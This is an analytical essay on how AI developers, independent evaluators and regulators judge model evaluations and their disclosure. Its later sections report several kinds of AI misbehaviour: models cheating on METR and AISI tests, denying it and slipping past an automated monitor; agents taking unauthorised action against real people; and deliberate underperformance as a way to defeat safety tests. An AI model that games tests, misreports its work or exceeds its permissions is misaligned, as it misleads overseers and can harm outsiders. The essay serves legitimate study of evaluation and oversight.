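Reuel and colleagues conclude that difficulty explains the gaps on privacy and labour, while the decline in environmental reporting reflects a change of priorities. The environmental explanation is convincing because, although a precise carbon footprint is difficult to calculate, a report could score 1 just by naming the hardware or the length of training. Meta averaged 2.75 on this topic across its models, so a large company can do it. Anthropic scored zero for every model, so its reporting did not decline. Outsiders could not supply the missing information, and the study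 found no third-party environmental results for Anthropic's models.

Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the lack of information on labour. The effect of reading violent material on a moderator's health is hard to measure, but a company can much more easily state how many people labelled the data, in which countries and for what pay, since it or its contractor should have records. The paper lists published standards for fair treatment of such workers.

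The developers' position is stronger on privacy. Scores there were low throughout, as one would expect if the problem had always been hard, and no test can show that a model will never reveal personal information. But the study counted 162 third-party results on privacy, so outsiders can test parts of the problem. Companies could report on those parts without claiming to have solved the rest.

Bias is an intermediate case. Developers reported more about it in 2022 than they do now. They are right that a general test of stereotypes cannot predict how a model will treat applicants when an employer uses it for hiring, but that was just as true in 2022. The political explanation for the decline fits the timing better, though it rests largely on one person's account.

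Developers could reply that the old tests were poor and that dropping them was an improvement. Reuel and colleagues cannot rule this out, because they scored how fully companies described their tests, not how good the tests were. But a company could have given that reason in a sentence, and the researchers looked for reports that openly disclosed the absence of an evaluation and found none.

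## How outside evaluators see evaluation

A developer can stop testing once it knows whether to release its product. Outside evaluators usually test to answer someone else's question, such as whether a hospital should buy the product or whether the public should worry about it. They tend to think tests should answer the public's questions as well as the company's. They also think a result means little to readers who don't know how the tester obtained it.

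*Under the radar?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, gives the broadest account of these views. Researchers at the institute, an independent British body that studies the social effects of data and AI, interviewed 16 experts between January and April 2024 and reviewed the published literature. The interviewees came from evaluation firms, universities and civil society groups, and at least two worked for companies that build models. Footnotes identify by number the interviewees who raised each point, so readers can count them, but those who didn't raise a point may still agree with it.

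Thirteen of the 16 interviewees said that tests can show that a model is unsafe but cannot prove that it is safe. Twelve said that the people a model is most likely to affect rarely have a say in how evaluators test it. Many other points came from only one or two people. The interviewees also disagreed on terms, with two treating evaluation as part of auditing and two treating auditing as part of evaluation.

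### Problems of theory, practice and society

The Ada Lovelace Institute sorted the problems with evaluation into theoretical, practical and social ones, and considered the theoretical problems the hardest to solve. The main theoretical problem is that a test may reveal little about how a model will behave in use. A model that passes the American bar exam may still fail at ordinary legal problems, or even at similar questions in another format. It is also impossible to list all the ways a general-purpose model might fail.

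One independent evaluator suggested learning from aviation, where regulators define safety for each category of aircraft instead of for all aircraft at once. AI evaluators would likewise look only for failures that matter in a particular use. But developers cannot foresee every use of a general model, so much of the testing would fall to the businesses that deploy it. Two interviewees doubted that these businesses wanted to spend money on the testing.

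Interviewees also disagreed about pass marks. Six doubted that anyone would ever define meaningful tests and thresholds, especially outside a narrow use, while three thought it possible with enough research. The evaluator who suggested the aviation approach is in both groups, which makes sense if pass marks are feasible for one use but not for a model in general.

More money would ease many of the practical problems. Red teaming needs experts, and in some subjects there are only a few in the world. Developers release new models every few months, so some results are out of date before the evaluators finish. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's answer. Customers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. This can undo its safeguards, so that the earlier test result no longer applies to the model they are using.

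The social problems concern who designs the tests and who can influence the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that what counts as a risk in a test depends on the experience and beliefs of the people who wrote it. Yet independent evaluators said their clients had never asked them to involve affected communities. One evaluator wanted to know who would pay for this involvement, and feared that testers would treat participants as mere data points. Another pointed out that it is hard to say which communities are affected when a test measures a general ability, such as cooperation.

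Interviewees described several ways a company could get the results it wanted. It could hire the evaluator most likely to be lenient, or keep editorial control over what the evaluator publishes. One interviewee said some companies avoided testing altogether so that nobody could hold them to account if a flaw was found later. Another suggested that evaluators publish their plans before they start, which would make a bad result harder to hide.

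### Whose questions the tests answer

The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that current evaluations seem to serve "corporate needs or academic curiosity rather than public or regulatory interests". This conclusion is prominent, but the footnotes give it limited support. Only one interviewee, the evaluator who proposed the aviation approach, said directly that current tests suit companies better than the public or regulators. Three others were concerned that tests do not match what regulators and the public need.

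The institute's example of how benchmarks become popular is better evidence. OpenAI reported GPT-3's scores on two benchmarks, HellaSwag and MMLU, and other developers then adopted them because this made comparison easy, with little regard for whether they measured anything of public concern. One academic built evaluations believing that people cared about them, but found that the few who did mostly wanted a single score showing that their model beat the others. This matches what benchmark builders in industry told Li and colleagues about publicity, so outsiders are not the only ones with this complaint.

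A test designed for a company can still be useful to the public. A developer that looks for security flaws to protect its own reputation also protects its users. But it has less reason to look for harms to people who are not its customers, such as job applicants whom an employer's AI tool rejects.

### What has changed since 2024

Developers and governments have since dealt with some of these complaints, but mostly in part.

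| Complaint in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing is voluntary | It is now compulsory in the EU for the most capable models, but still voluntary in the United States and Britain. |
| Outsiders struggle to get access, which often depends on knowing the company | Several outside bodies tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with OpenAI's permission. |
| Developers can train a model on the test questions | NIST's platform avoids this, but public benchmarks are still exposed. |
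| Evaluators lack common standards | NIST and NAAIMES have begun to issue guidance, but it does not cover red teaming. |
| Tests ignore the people affected | There is little sign of change, at least among the people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed about red-teaming datasets. |

Access has improved most, but a company can still choose who gets it when no law gives outsiders a right to test. Standards have improved least in red teaming, where interviewees expected the most trouble.

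### How the tester obtained the result

Suppose two firms each report that a model failed to break into a company's computer network. One firm had two days with the public version, which refuses most such requests. The other had two months, a version without safeguards and help from the developer's engineers. The second result is far more reassuring, even though both firms report the same finding.

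Staufer and colleagues propose an audit card, a checklist meant to prevent this confusion. They took its contents from 25 earlier papers, scoring each on how strongly it called for a given kind of information. Auditors filling in the card would provide six kinds of information, justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations of their work.

They then checked 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025, and 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies. For each kind of information, they gave a report 0 if it left the information out, 1 if it covered it minimally and 2 if it covered it thoroughly. The table counts the reports that scored at least 1 and the frameworks that require or recommend disclosure.

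| Information | What the card asks | Reports (of 20) | Frameworks (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | What expertise and background do they have? | 12 | 11 |
| Scope | Which version did they test, and for which threats? | 20 | 15 |
| Method | How did they run the tests, and what do the scores mean? | 20 | 13 |
| Access and resources | What could they see, and how much time, money and computing power did they have? | 7 | 2 |
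| Integrity | Who chose and paid them, and do they have conflicts of interest? | 3 | 8 |
| Review and communication | Who checked the work, and how can readers send corrections? | 18 | 16 |

The reports averaged 0.86 out of 2 across all items. They were weakest on the facts a reader would need to compare the two firms in the example. Only three reports gave any information on integrity, and they mostly described contracts with people recruited for comparison with the model rather than contracts with the auditors. No report stated which later changes, such as further training, would make its findings obsolete.

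The seven reports from outside evaluators scored only a little higher than the 13 from developers, averaging just under 1.0 against about 0.8. The seven came from Apollo Research, the British AI Security Institute (two of them jointly with its American counterpart) and METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. All seven scored zero on integrity. The case for trusting outside evaluators rests on their independence, but these reports gave readers no way to check it. The scores measure how much a report disclosed, so a test with a low-scoring report may still have been good.

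Staufer and colleagues could use remarks from only one interviewee at an AI developer, who gave two explanations for such gaps. Evaluators run short of time, and some believe that technical detail is enough to show the quality of their work. The frameworks did little to close the gaps. Only two, and none of the six company policies, called for disclosure of the auditors' access and resources. The two were the EU's rules, including a code of practice then in draft, and the International AI Safety Report. These findings date from April 2025, and the American executive order in the sample had been repealed by then.

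### How much to disclose

Staufer and colleagues planned to ask people who write evaluation reports how much transparency is right and what risks it carries. Their paper records no open disagreement on this among the eight interviewees whose answers they analysed. Interviewees commented more on who reads the reports. Two said policymakers have little time or technical background and read the reports only at a high level. Four wanted the card to set different priorities for different readers.

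The paper accepts some limits on disclosure, such as describing the auditors' backgrounds as a group, without names, and redacting confidential details. It also concedes that the extra paperwork could burden small firms and take time away from urgent testing.

Seven of the people the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed saw documentation as a key part of what makes a test useful. But one of the seven, who worked for a developer, said that companies were often reluctant to write down the details because they feared liability. Britain's AI Safety Institute had a better reason for secrecy in 2024, when it kept details of its methods confidential so that developers could not tailor their models to its tests. Without those details, however, the public cannot judge whether the tests were any good.

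Evaluators can partly avoid this problem, because most of the information requested on an audit card would not help anyone cheat. They can keep every question secret and still disclose who paid for the test, how long it took and whether the model's safeguards were on. Fear of giving away the answers is a good reason to withhold test questions, but it does not explain the zero scores for integrity.

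### Who gets to look for flaws

Even full disclosure would not settle which harms the testers looked for. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues examined this in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* by interviewing 26 people who organised or took part in red teaming and observing three public events. The researchers work for Data & Society, a research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit that had helped to host one of the events, so they were not detached observers.

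That event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a large computer security conference. Participants competed for points by making models from eight developers fail in 21 specified ways, including false statements and bias. The format suited people who enjoy breaking things, but gave them little reason to look for harms that were not on the list.

At an event run by the AI Democracy Projects, state and local election officials and experts on AI and elections put the same questions to five models and rated the answers for accuracy, bias, completeness and harm. An election official is likely to notice a wrong registration deadline that a hacker would miss. SeedAI and Black Tech Street ran another event in the Greenwood District of Tulsa, Oklahoma, where participants tried to make models fail but also tried out practical uses in areas important to Black life.

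The three events differed in their tasks and methods as well as their guests, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the choice of guests. The events still show that an organiser makes several decisions about harm before anyone types a prompt.

Organisers also decide whether to ask participants for attacks. In the online challenge Adversarial Nibbler, participants looked for innocent-looking requests that led image generators to produce harmful pictures. The request "people eating fried chicken and watermelon" produced racist stereotypes of Black people. Someone told to think like an attacker might never have tried it. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

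Testers must also decide what counts as a failure. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. The widely accepted explanation was that Google had been adding words about diversity to users' requests so that pictures of chief executives, for example, would not show only white men. A tester who checked only for stereotypes might have approved the change, while a historian would have objected. One interviewee, who worked on AI safety in industry, defined a failure as anything a human would say should not have happened. She had helped organise a public competition because she thought a broad range of people should keep defining what safety means.

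Singh and colleagues argue that public testing events let people judge finished systems but give them no say over systems still in development. Selecting participants better would not change this, because the developer has already chosen the training data and the rules of behaviour by the time the public tests a system. Participants can report a bad answer, but the company decides whether to act on it.

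### Catastrophic risks and everyday harms

Evaluators disagree most about which harms deserve attention. Some test whether a model could help to build a biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack or escape human control. Others look for harms that people meet in ordinary use, such as bias and false information. Evaluators also disagree about what to call the work. A cybersecurity practitioner told Singh and colleagues that people in his field get "really salty" when others apply the term "red teaming" to fairness and ethics. Another said that much of what AI companies call red teaming was ordinary checking that they should have done before release.

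Singh and colleagues say they focus on harms such as stereotyping and toxic language, although they also consider help with weapons worth testing for. They describe a fear among elected officials, government staff and civil society groups that government AI safety agencies would put "theoretical" risks first. In 2024 this fear centred on whom the agencies might hire.

Evaluators of catastrophic risks have a stronger reply now than they did then, at least on hacking. GPT-6 Astra's results on Irregular's challenges, which used real software and hardware, show that the ability to hack is no longer theoretical. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct, because a high score on virology questions does not show that someone could make a weapon. But waiting for real cases before testing would be reckless when the harm might kill very large numbers of people.

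Critics have also questioned the quality of the research. In December 2023 members of the US House science committee wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from criticism by subject experts. The warning was fair for a young field, but some studies were already well designed. RAND, an American research organisation, asked teams to plan simulated biological attacks and gave only some of them a language model. By comparing the teams, RAND could estimate what the model added to information already on the internet, which it could not have done just by collecting alarming answers.

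Tests for everyday harm face the opposite objection, that their target is too vague. One of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees said that people who test whether models help with weapons at least know what threats to look for, whereas discrimination is harder to define and can take many forms. That is true of bias in general, but much less so of bias in a particular product. For example, a tester can send a hiring tool pairs of identical CVs under different names and count how often the ranking changes. Weapons tests can be vague too. Another interviewee said it was hard to know how much real danger a higher score represents.

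Each side can also argue that the other's concerns get too much attention, depending on what one counts. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that most tests in a collection of safety and ethics tests compiled up to December 2023 concerned bias and the representation of groups in text. On that measure, catastrophic risks were neglected. But the early outside tests of GPT-6 Astra, done before its release, concentrated on dangerous abilities, misbehaviour and safeguards. Reuel and colleagues also found that developers' own release reports covered bias less fully in 2025 than in 2022.

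Evaluators of everyday harms such as bias have many published tests, but they often have to run them on models that are already on sale. They can still find problems, but too late to influence the release. Evaluators of catastrophic risks are more likely to see a model early, partly because developers have written those risks into their own safety policies. A bias evaluator could accept everything catastrophic-risk evaluators say about biological weapons and still object to their earlier access.

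## How regulators and government evaluators see evaluation

People in government usually read test results on someone else's behalf. An adviser may have to tell a minister whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, and a lawyer may have to defend a finding against the company that built the model. Officials want evidence they can compare across companies, trace to whoever produced it, and explain to people who have never run a test.

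What they need also depends on their job. Suppose a model scores 70% on a set of hacking tasks. A government evaluator will ask whether the model would have done better with more time or better tools. Policy staff will ask who measured the 70% and what last year's model scored. An enforcement official, who may have to show that a company broke a rule, will ask whether the company could successfully dispute the result.

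### What policy readers and technical readers ask for

The most detailed study of government readers is *Evaluation Cards*. Reuel and colleagues held 12 interviews for it between February and April 2026, while designing a website that collects published test results and shows what each result leaves out. They asked interviewees what they were trying to decide when they looked at results, what information was usually missing and what frustrated them. Each interviewee then tried the website while thinking aloud.

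Reuel and colleagues counted five of the 12 as policy interviewees: the four who worked in government and the head of policy at a non-profit. All five wanted to know who had reported a score, especially whether it was the developer or an outsider. They also all said that policy staff need clear conclusions because they have little time to piece together technical details. Policy interviewees worried more than technical interviewees about gaps in the documentation around a score.

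The two groups often had the same concern but needed different answers, so the website has a mode for each.

| Concern | Who raised it | What technical readers see | What policy readers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could someone repeat the test? | All seven technical and four policy interviewees | A list of the missing settings | "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." |
| Can I compare these scores? | Two technical and two policy interviewees | The size of the gap and the settings that differed | A warning in ordinary language |
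| How did the tester score the answers? | Four technical interviewees | The scoring rule, its range and any model used as a judge | One sentence, such as "Higher scores rank higher" |

An appendix describes a typical technical reader and a typical policy reader. The technical reader wants to know whether a score reliably measures what the model can do. The policy reader asks, "Can I trust this claim for decision-making, and what are the caveats?" Policy readers include regulators, members of standards bodies and staff of government safety institutes, who may not be technical experts. This description poorly fits the three government interviewees who work on evaluation, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that these three had both policy and technical needs.

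It also means that much of the evidence about policy staff is second-hand. When an official who runs tests says that policymakers need a short summary, she is describing what her readers need. Only the fourth government interviewee, the politician's assistant, had a purely policy role. The paper groups the answers into themes, so readers cannot tell what decision any particular official had to make. Its quotations from policy interviewees are about the website, which one government tester called "better than all of these other means" of reviewing results. The head of policy at the non-profit said "it's huge" how much time the website saved. Both comments suggest that finding and checking results is currently slow.

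### What the public record gives them

Reuel and colleagues also used the website's database to audit published results and measure how often a reader could get the information the interviewees wanted. On 4 June 2026, the database held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations.

In an audit of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to run the test again. For most benchmarks, the audit required only the temperature and the maximum answer length. Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary between attempts. The length limit matters because a model that reasons at length may run out of space before it reaches a conclusion. Tests of agents also needed a record of the plan and limits the agent worked under, which none of them had.

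The gap was wider in developers' own reports. The database had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

The 96.5% figure may overstate how often settings go unpublished. Software collected many of the results from leaderboards, so the database could be missing a setting given only in a paper's appendix. The audit also did not check for details such as the hardware, so even an entry with both settings could be impossible to reproduce exactly.

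**Understanding a benchmark.** The audit also checked 28 items of information about each benchmark, including its purpose and known limitations. The median benchmark had 10.7% of them, or about three. The median is low mainly because much of the information comes from automatically generated descriptions, and the system had these for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks at the time. Among the benchmarks used to test OpenAI's GPT-5, those with a description had 93% of the items and the rest had 11%.

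An official who wants to check a benchmark result against a second source will rarely find one. For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. That party was often an outsider rather than the model's developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones, but for just 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The usual problem is therefore that nobody has checked the outsider's figure. More organisations report results for well-known models and benchmarks. Nineteen had done so for GPT-5, and on MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, 41% of the models had results from at least two organisations.

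The database had 181 cases in which several organisations reported the same model's score on the same benchmark with the same scoring rule. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, or more than 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

Some of the differences are large. Published scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. An adviser who found only the lower figure could conclude that a rival scoring 92% was better at mathematics. Two organisations reported MMLU-Pro scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Meta's Llama 3.2, though they may have tested different sizes of the model.

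The audit could well contain such mix-ups. In a sample check, the software that matches different names for the same model or benchmark was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. The 5% threshold is also not adjusted for chance. On a test with 50 questions, a difference of three answers is enough to cross it.

Reuel and colleagues also report disagreement in only 7.2% of the pairs with results from several parties. There were roughly 900 such pairs, and the software apparently had directly comparable scores for at most 181 of them. The 51.9% figure is therefore the better guide to how often comparable reports disagree, but it comes from a small and unusual part of the record.

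### The British institute on its own work

In October 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the fullest early account by a government evaluator of its own work. After about a year of testing, the institute considered the science "too nascent" for an outside body to certify a model as safe. It saw its role as checking companies' claims, helping them fix weaknesses and preparing the government for new risks. It also thought a state body could use national security information that private testers would not have.

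The institute wanted each test to follow from a risk model, an account of how an ability could lead to harm. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, for example, the prompts should resemble what a beginner would type. It hoped eventually to set thresholds in advance for which results should trigger action, so that policy staff would not have to decide what a score means after seeing it.

Time was a problem, especially before a release, so the institute was trying out three levels of testing:

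- Light testing is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting. It covers many subjects but gives low confidence.
- Standard testing follows if the first results suggest a worrying increase in ability. Staff spend one to two weeks looking for better ways to bring out what the model can do, with some help from experts.
- Elevated testing takes several weeks, and can include experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a task compared with tools such as internet search.

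The weakness of this system is that if the light tests miss a dangerous ability, the slower tests for it may never be run. The AI Security Institute acknowledged this and called it an open question. Its later work gives some reason for concern. In mid-2026 it reported that agents' measured abilities changed when they could use more computing power. It also found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, so high scores need checking too.

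To save time, the institute wrote and approved much of each report, including the methods and the kind of headline findings to expect, before it received the model. The procedure it described was internal. One of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees proposed something similar but wanted evaluators to publish their plans.

It also listed what it needed from companies, whose consent it depends on:

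- a version of the model trained to help with any request, as well as the version the public would use
- the ability to switch safeguards off and to train the model further
- regular discussions with the company's own testers, and their results
- a promise not to record the institute's questions.

The institute wanted companies to trust its findings without seeing all of its methods. It also protected the companies' secrets by giving code names to each main company and each pre-release test.

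In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledged that the institute had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. A private warning lets a company fix a weakness before release, but it doesn't help an official in another country compare two models. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents the new report as shared evidence for government, industry and researchers, and says the report will inform policy decisions.

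By then the institute's director was also describing a "more focused remit", which the AI Security Institute linked to its change of name from "Safety" to "Security". The 2024 account's section on security was mostly about preventing information leaks, and the account barely considered the need to contain the models themselves. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. On 1 October it described changes to its security and the work that remained.

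### What government evaluators agree on

The shared statements of the institutes in NAAIMES, which has ten members including the United States, Britain and the EU, show what government testers think a good report contains. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026, records agreement that evaluators should state the purpose of a test before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report each test separately, and make the main findings understandable to policymakers. These points closely match what the policy interviewees told Reuel and colleagues. The members did not agree on how much to disclose about dangerous abilities or on whether every report should follow the same template.

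NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) develops the advice on comparison. Evaluators should always mark answers from different models in the same way, but they need not always give the models the same prompts. A prompt that suits one model may confuse another, so evaluators who use identical prompts can underestimate what the second model can do. If a minister wants to know the most dangerous thing each model could do, it is fairer to adapt the prompts and record every change. Some of the disagreements in the audit may have arisen in this way, because two organisations measured different things for good reasons.

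Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources advises evaluators to record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods, according to a summary of its guidance, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*. If evaluators also published these details, much of the gap found in the audit would close. But the guidance is for outside evaluators, and developers' own reports included the fewest settings.

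Members of the network have also published their own views. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking who will use a result and which findings would change what that person does next. This would give policy staff fewer reports they cannot use. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone cause harm or let developers train on the test questions. The post describes good reporting as necessary for meaningful oversight.

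These are official statements that institutions agreed or approved, so they probably leave out disagreements among staff. They also serve national aims. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the American centre would use the network's discussions to advocate for US interests as well as rigorous measurement.

### Evidence that a company can challenge

Enforcement officials have left less evidence of their views, so their needs must be inferred mainly from the rules they work under. The European Commission's *Article 92* page explains that the EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can test a general-purpose model to assess compliance or investigate large-scale risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out the procedure.

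The Commission may ask for as much access as a company's own employees have, including access to a model's source code and its weights, the numbers it learns in training. It may also require the company to switch off any logging that would show what the testers did. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. A tester paid by OpenAI in the spring might therefore have trouble qualifying to examine a Google model in the autumn. Audit cards cover similar information.

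If the Commission intends to fine a company, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can see every document the findings mention, with confidential parts removed, and a few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see much more of the file. Missing test settings are a nuisance to researchers, but they could make the Commission lose its case. If the findings rely on a test with no record of the temperature or the number of attempts, the company's experts could rerun it with different settings, get a better score and argue that the Commission's result was an accident.

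Enforcement officials therefore have less freedom than the British institute to keep their methods secret. Switching off logs hides the questions during a test, but the Commission may later have to reveal some of them to prove its case, which would make them less useful for testing the company's next model. The regulation protects confidential material and the Commission's internal documents, so officials could withhold part of a test, but a company can hardly respond to a finding without an explanation of it.

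### Little research on regulators themselves

Regulators are the least studied of the three groups. No published survey or interview study appears to cover how staff of the EU AI Office, national authorities or American agencies view the testing of AI models. The AI Office has enough relevant staff to survey. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work* reports that more than 40 of them work in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds.

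In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on how independent and how well qualified outside evaluators should be. The AI Office was evidently still deciding whose results to trust, though we cannot tell from the invitation which answer its staff preferred. Academic work on the subject is at an early stage. *Regulatory Policies on Ethics Evaluations for Large-Scale AI Systems* (Gupta, 2025) describes ongoing research into relations between regulators and the people who build and test AI.

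There is more evidence about the comments that regulators receive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 comments that companies, universities and others sent to American federal agencies in response to 40 proposals and requests for information on AI, using language models to extract the sources each comment cited. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and legal sources. The sample leaves out attachments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, so it represents organisations better than the public.

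The comments cannot show which evidence officials believed, so Tran and colleagues point to research on other kinds of regulation. In one survey, 115 former staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. But a study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Its author argued that agencies cite comments partly to protect their decisions in court. If AI regulators do the same, they may ask for careful test results even after they have made up their minds, and a survey of what evidence they value would not reveal this.

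## Whether a test result can support a decision to release a model

Developers, evaluators and regulators disagree about whether a good test result is a reason to release a model, though few of them dispute that a bad result can be a reason to hold one back. Developers do rely on good results to justify a release, as OpenAI did when it judged GPT-6 Astra's safeguards sufficient. But in 2024 neither Britain's AI Safety Institute nor most of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees thought that tests could prove a model safe.

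### From a failed task to a safe model

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the reasoning behind developers' safety policies into four steps. Evaluators first name a threat, such as a criminal with little training using the model to break into a hospital's computers. They then design a proxy task, an exercise that stands in for the crime, such as breaking into a practice network. Next they try to get the model to do the task. If the model succeeds, the developer holds it back or adds protection. If the model fails, the developer concludes that it probably couldn't help with the real crime either.

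Each step depends on an assumption.

| Step | What must be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Name the threats | Evaluators have thought of every serious way the model could cause harm. | An attacker, or the model itself, finds a way that nobody listed. |
| Design a proxy task | Nothing that fails the proxy could manage the real thing. | The real attack has an easier route that avoids the skill in the test. |
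| Try to make the model do it | Evaluators have brought out the best the model can do. | They lack time or know-how, or the model underperforms on purpose. |
| Treat failure as evidence of safety | All of the above hold at once. | One gap is enough to let a dangerous model through. |

A proxy task can show that a model is safe only if a model that fails it would also fail at real attacks. A very hard exercise is a poor test of safety, because a model can fail it and still manage an easier attack. A simple skill that every attack requires would be a better test, but such skills are hard to find. For example, a model that can't exploit software flaws might still write an email that persuades a nurse to give up a password.

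Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think evaluators may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because evaluators then only have to match what human attackers could think of and do. Evaluators can also give themselves an advantage. In its cyber tests, for example, the AI Security Institute switches off the developers' filters and allows internet access. A model that fails under those conditions is unlikely to do better for an ordinary customer. Success is harder to interpret, because the public gets the model with its filters on.

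Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify the assumptions for a model that causes harm on its own initiative. Such a model might use a method no human would try. Evaluators would also need to find the true limit of its abilities, and they would have no human attacker to compare it with. AISI found that even in ordinary tests, measured ability depends on how much computing power an agent may use. A model may therefore fail a test partly because the tester limited its computing power.

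Developers also use tests to judge whether the next model will be dangerous. They look for precursors, which are weaker abilities they expect to appear before a dangerous one. This works only if the gap between the two is wide enough for a test to fall inside it. If a developer tests each time it doubles the computing power used in training, and both abilities appear within one doubling, it gets no warning. Barnett and Thiergart wrote that nobody could predict the size of this gap, or even whether there is one. A good record of past forecasts would give some confidence, but they found that none existed.

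Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their safety tests and justify them to outside experts, and that development stop if the justification is inadequate. This is more demanding than a disclosure rule, because they believe that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified. A regulator who applied the proposal strictly to high-risk systems might have to halt work on them at once. Developers could accept the paper's analysis but still reject this remedy, arguing that no industry can justify every assumption behind its safety tests to that standard.

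A clean result can be useful even when the assumptions behind it are imperfect. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous in some way, and a test flags 80 of them and no safe models. Of the 920 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, so a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being dangerous, down from 10% before the test. However, nobody knows what share of dangerous models a real test catches.

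### How practitioners use scores

Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people about benchmarks in September 2024, eight of them in research, eight in product development and three in policy. They asked what benchmarks were for, how satisfied people were with them, and what the risks were of using them to make decisions. Everyone used benchmarks to compare models, but the groups differed on how much a better score mattered.

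For researchers, a better score was often enough. One team leader said that a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark, and a PhD student said "the goal in academia is to just push the number higher". The benchmark gives researchers a shared measure of progress, and small errors in it harm no one.

Product and policy staff needed to know whether a model was good enough, which a ranking does not show. If three models score 70%, 74% and 78% on legal questions, a law firm learns which is best but not whether any is fit to advise a client. A senior engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but poor for comparing two people's health.

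Many interviewees also thought the tests were too far from real use. A researcher working on medical models found that multiple-choice scores were a poor guide to how models did in a clinic. Another interviewee developed safety benchmarks at a company whose own definition of safety made public benchmarks unsuitable. He got "very nervous" when colleagues called a model ready to launch because of a benchmark, since nobody could know how people would use the model. He preferred to add red teaming and trials with test users. A software developer said he had never seen anyone use a benchmark to decide whether to launch.

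Bad scores had more influence than good ones. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. The safety researcher described colleagues working late to replace a model version whose scores had dropped just before release. Hardy and colleagues concluded that a low score can stop a model's release, but a high score does not guarantee it.

This fits Barnett and Thiergart's analysis, but it is only indirect evidence about dangerous abilities. Most interviewees were discussing whether a model did its job well, and none of the three policy participants was described as a regulator.

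### Tests that have worn out

One policy researcher in the 2024 study said he would be very surprised if many current benchmarks were still in use in five years. Some evaluators had trouble much sooner. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, judged by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

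The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

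METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, basing this partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well have been right, but METR is an outside evaluator, and after its own test failed it relied partly on the developer's figures.

Cheating is common elsewhere too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined hacking exercises in which models had to find a hidden code without breaking certain rules. Every model tried to break them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI treats these as minimum figures because its automated monitor misses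 some attempts.

When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI also checks transcripts by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. But checking by hand takes time, and there is little of it before a release.

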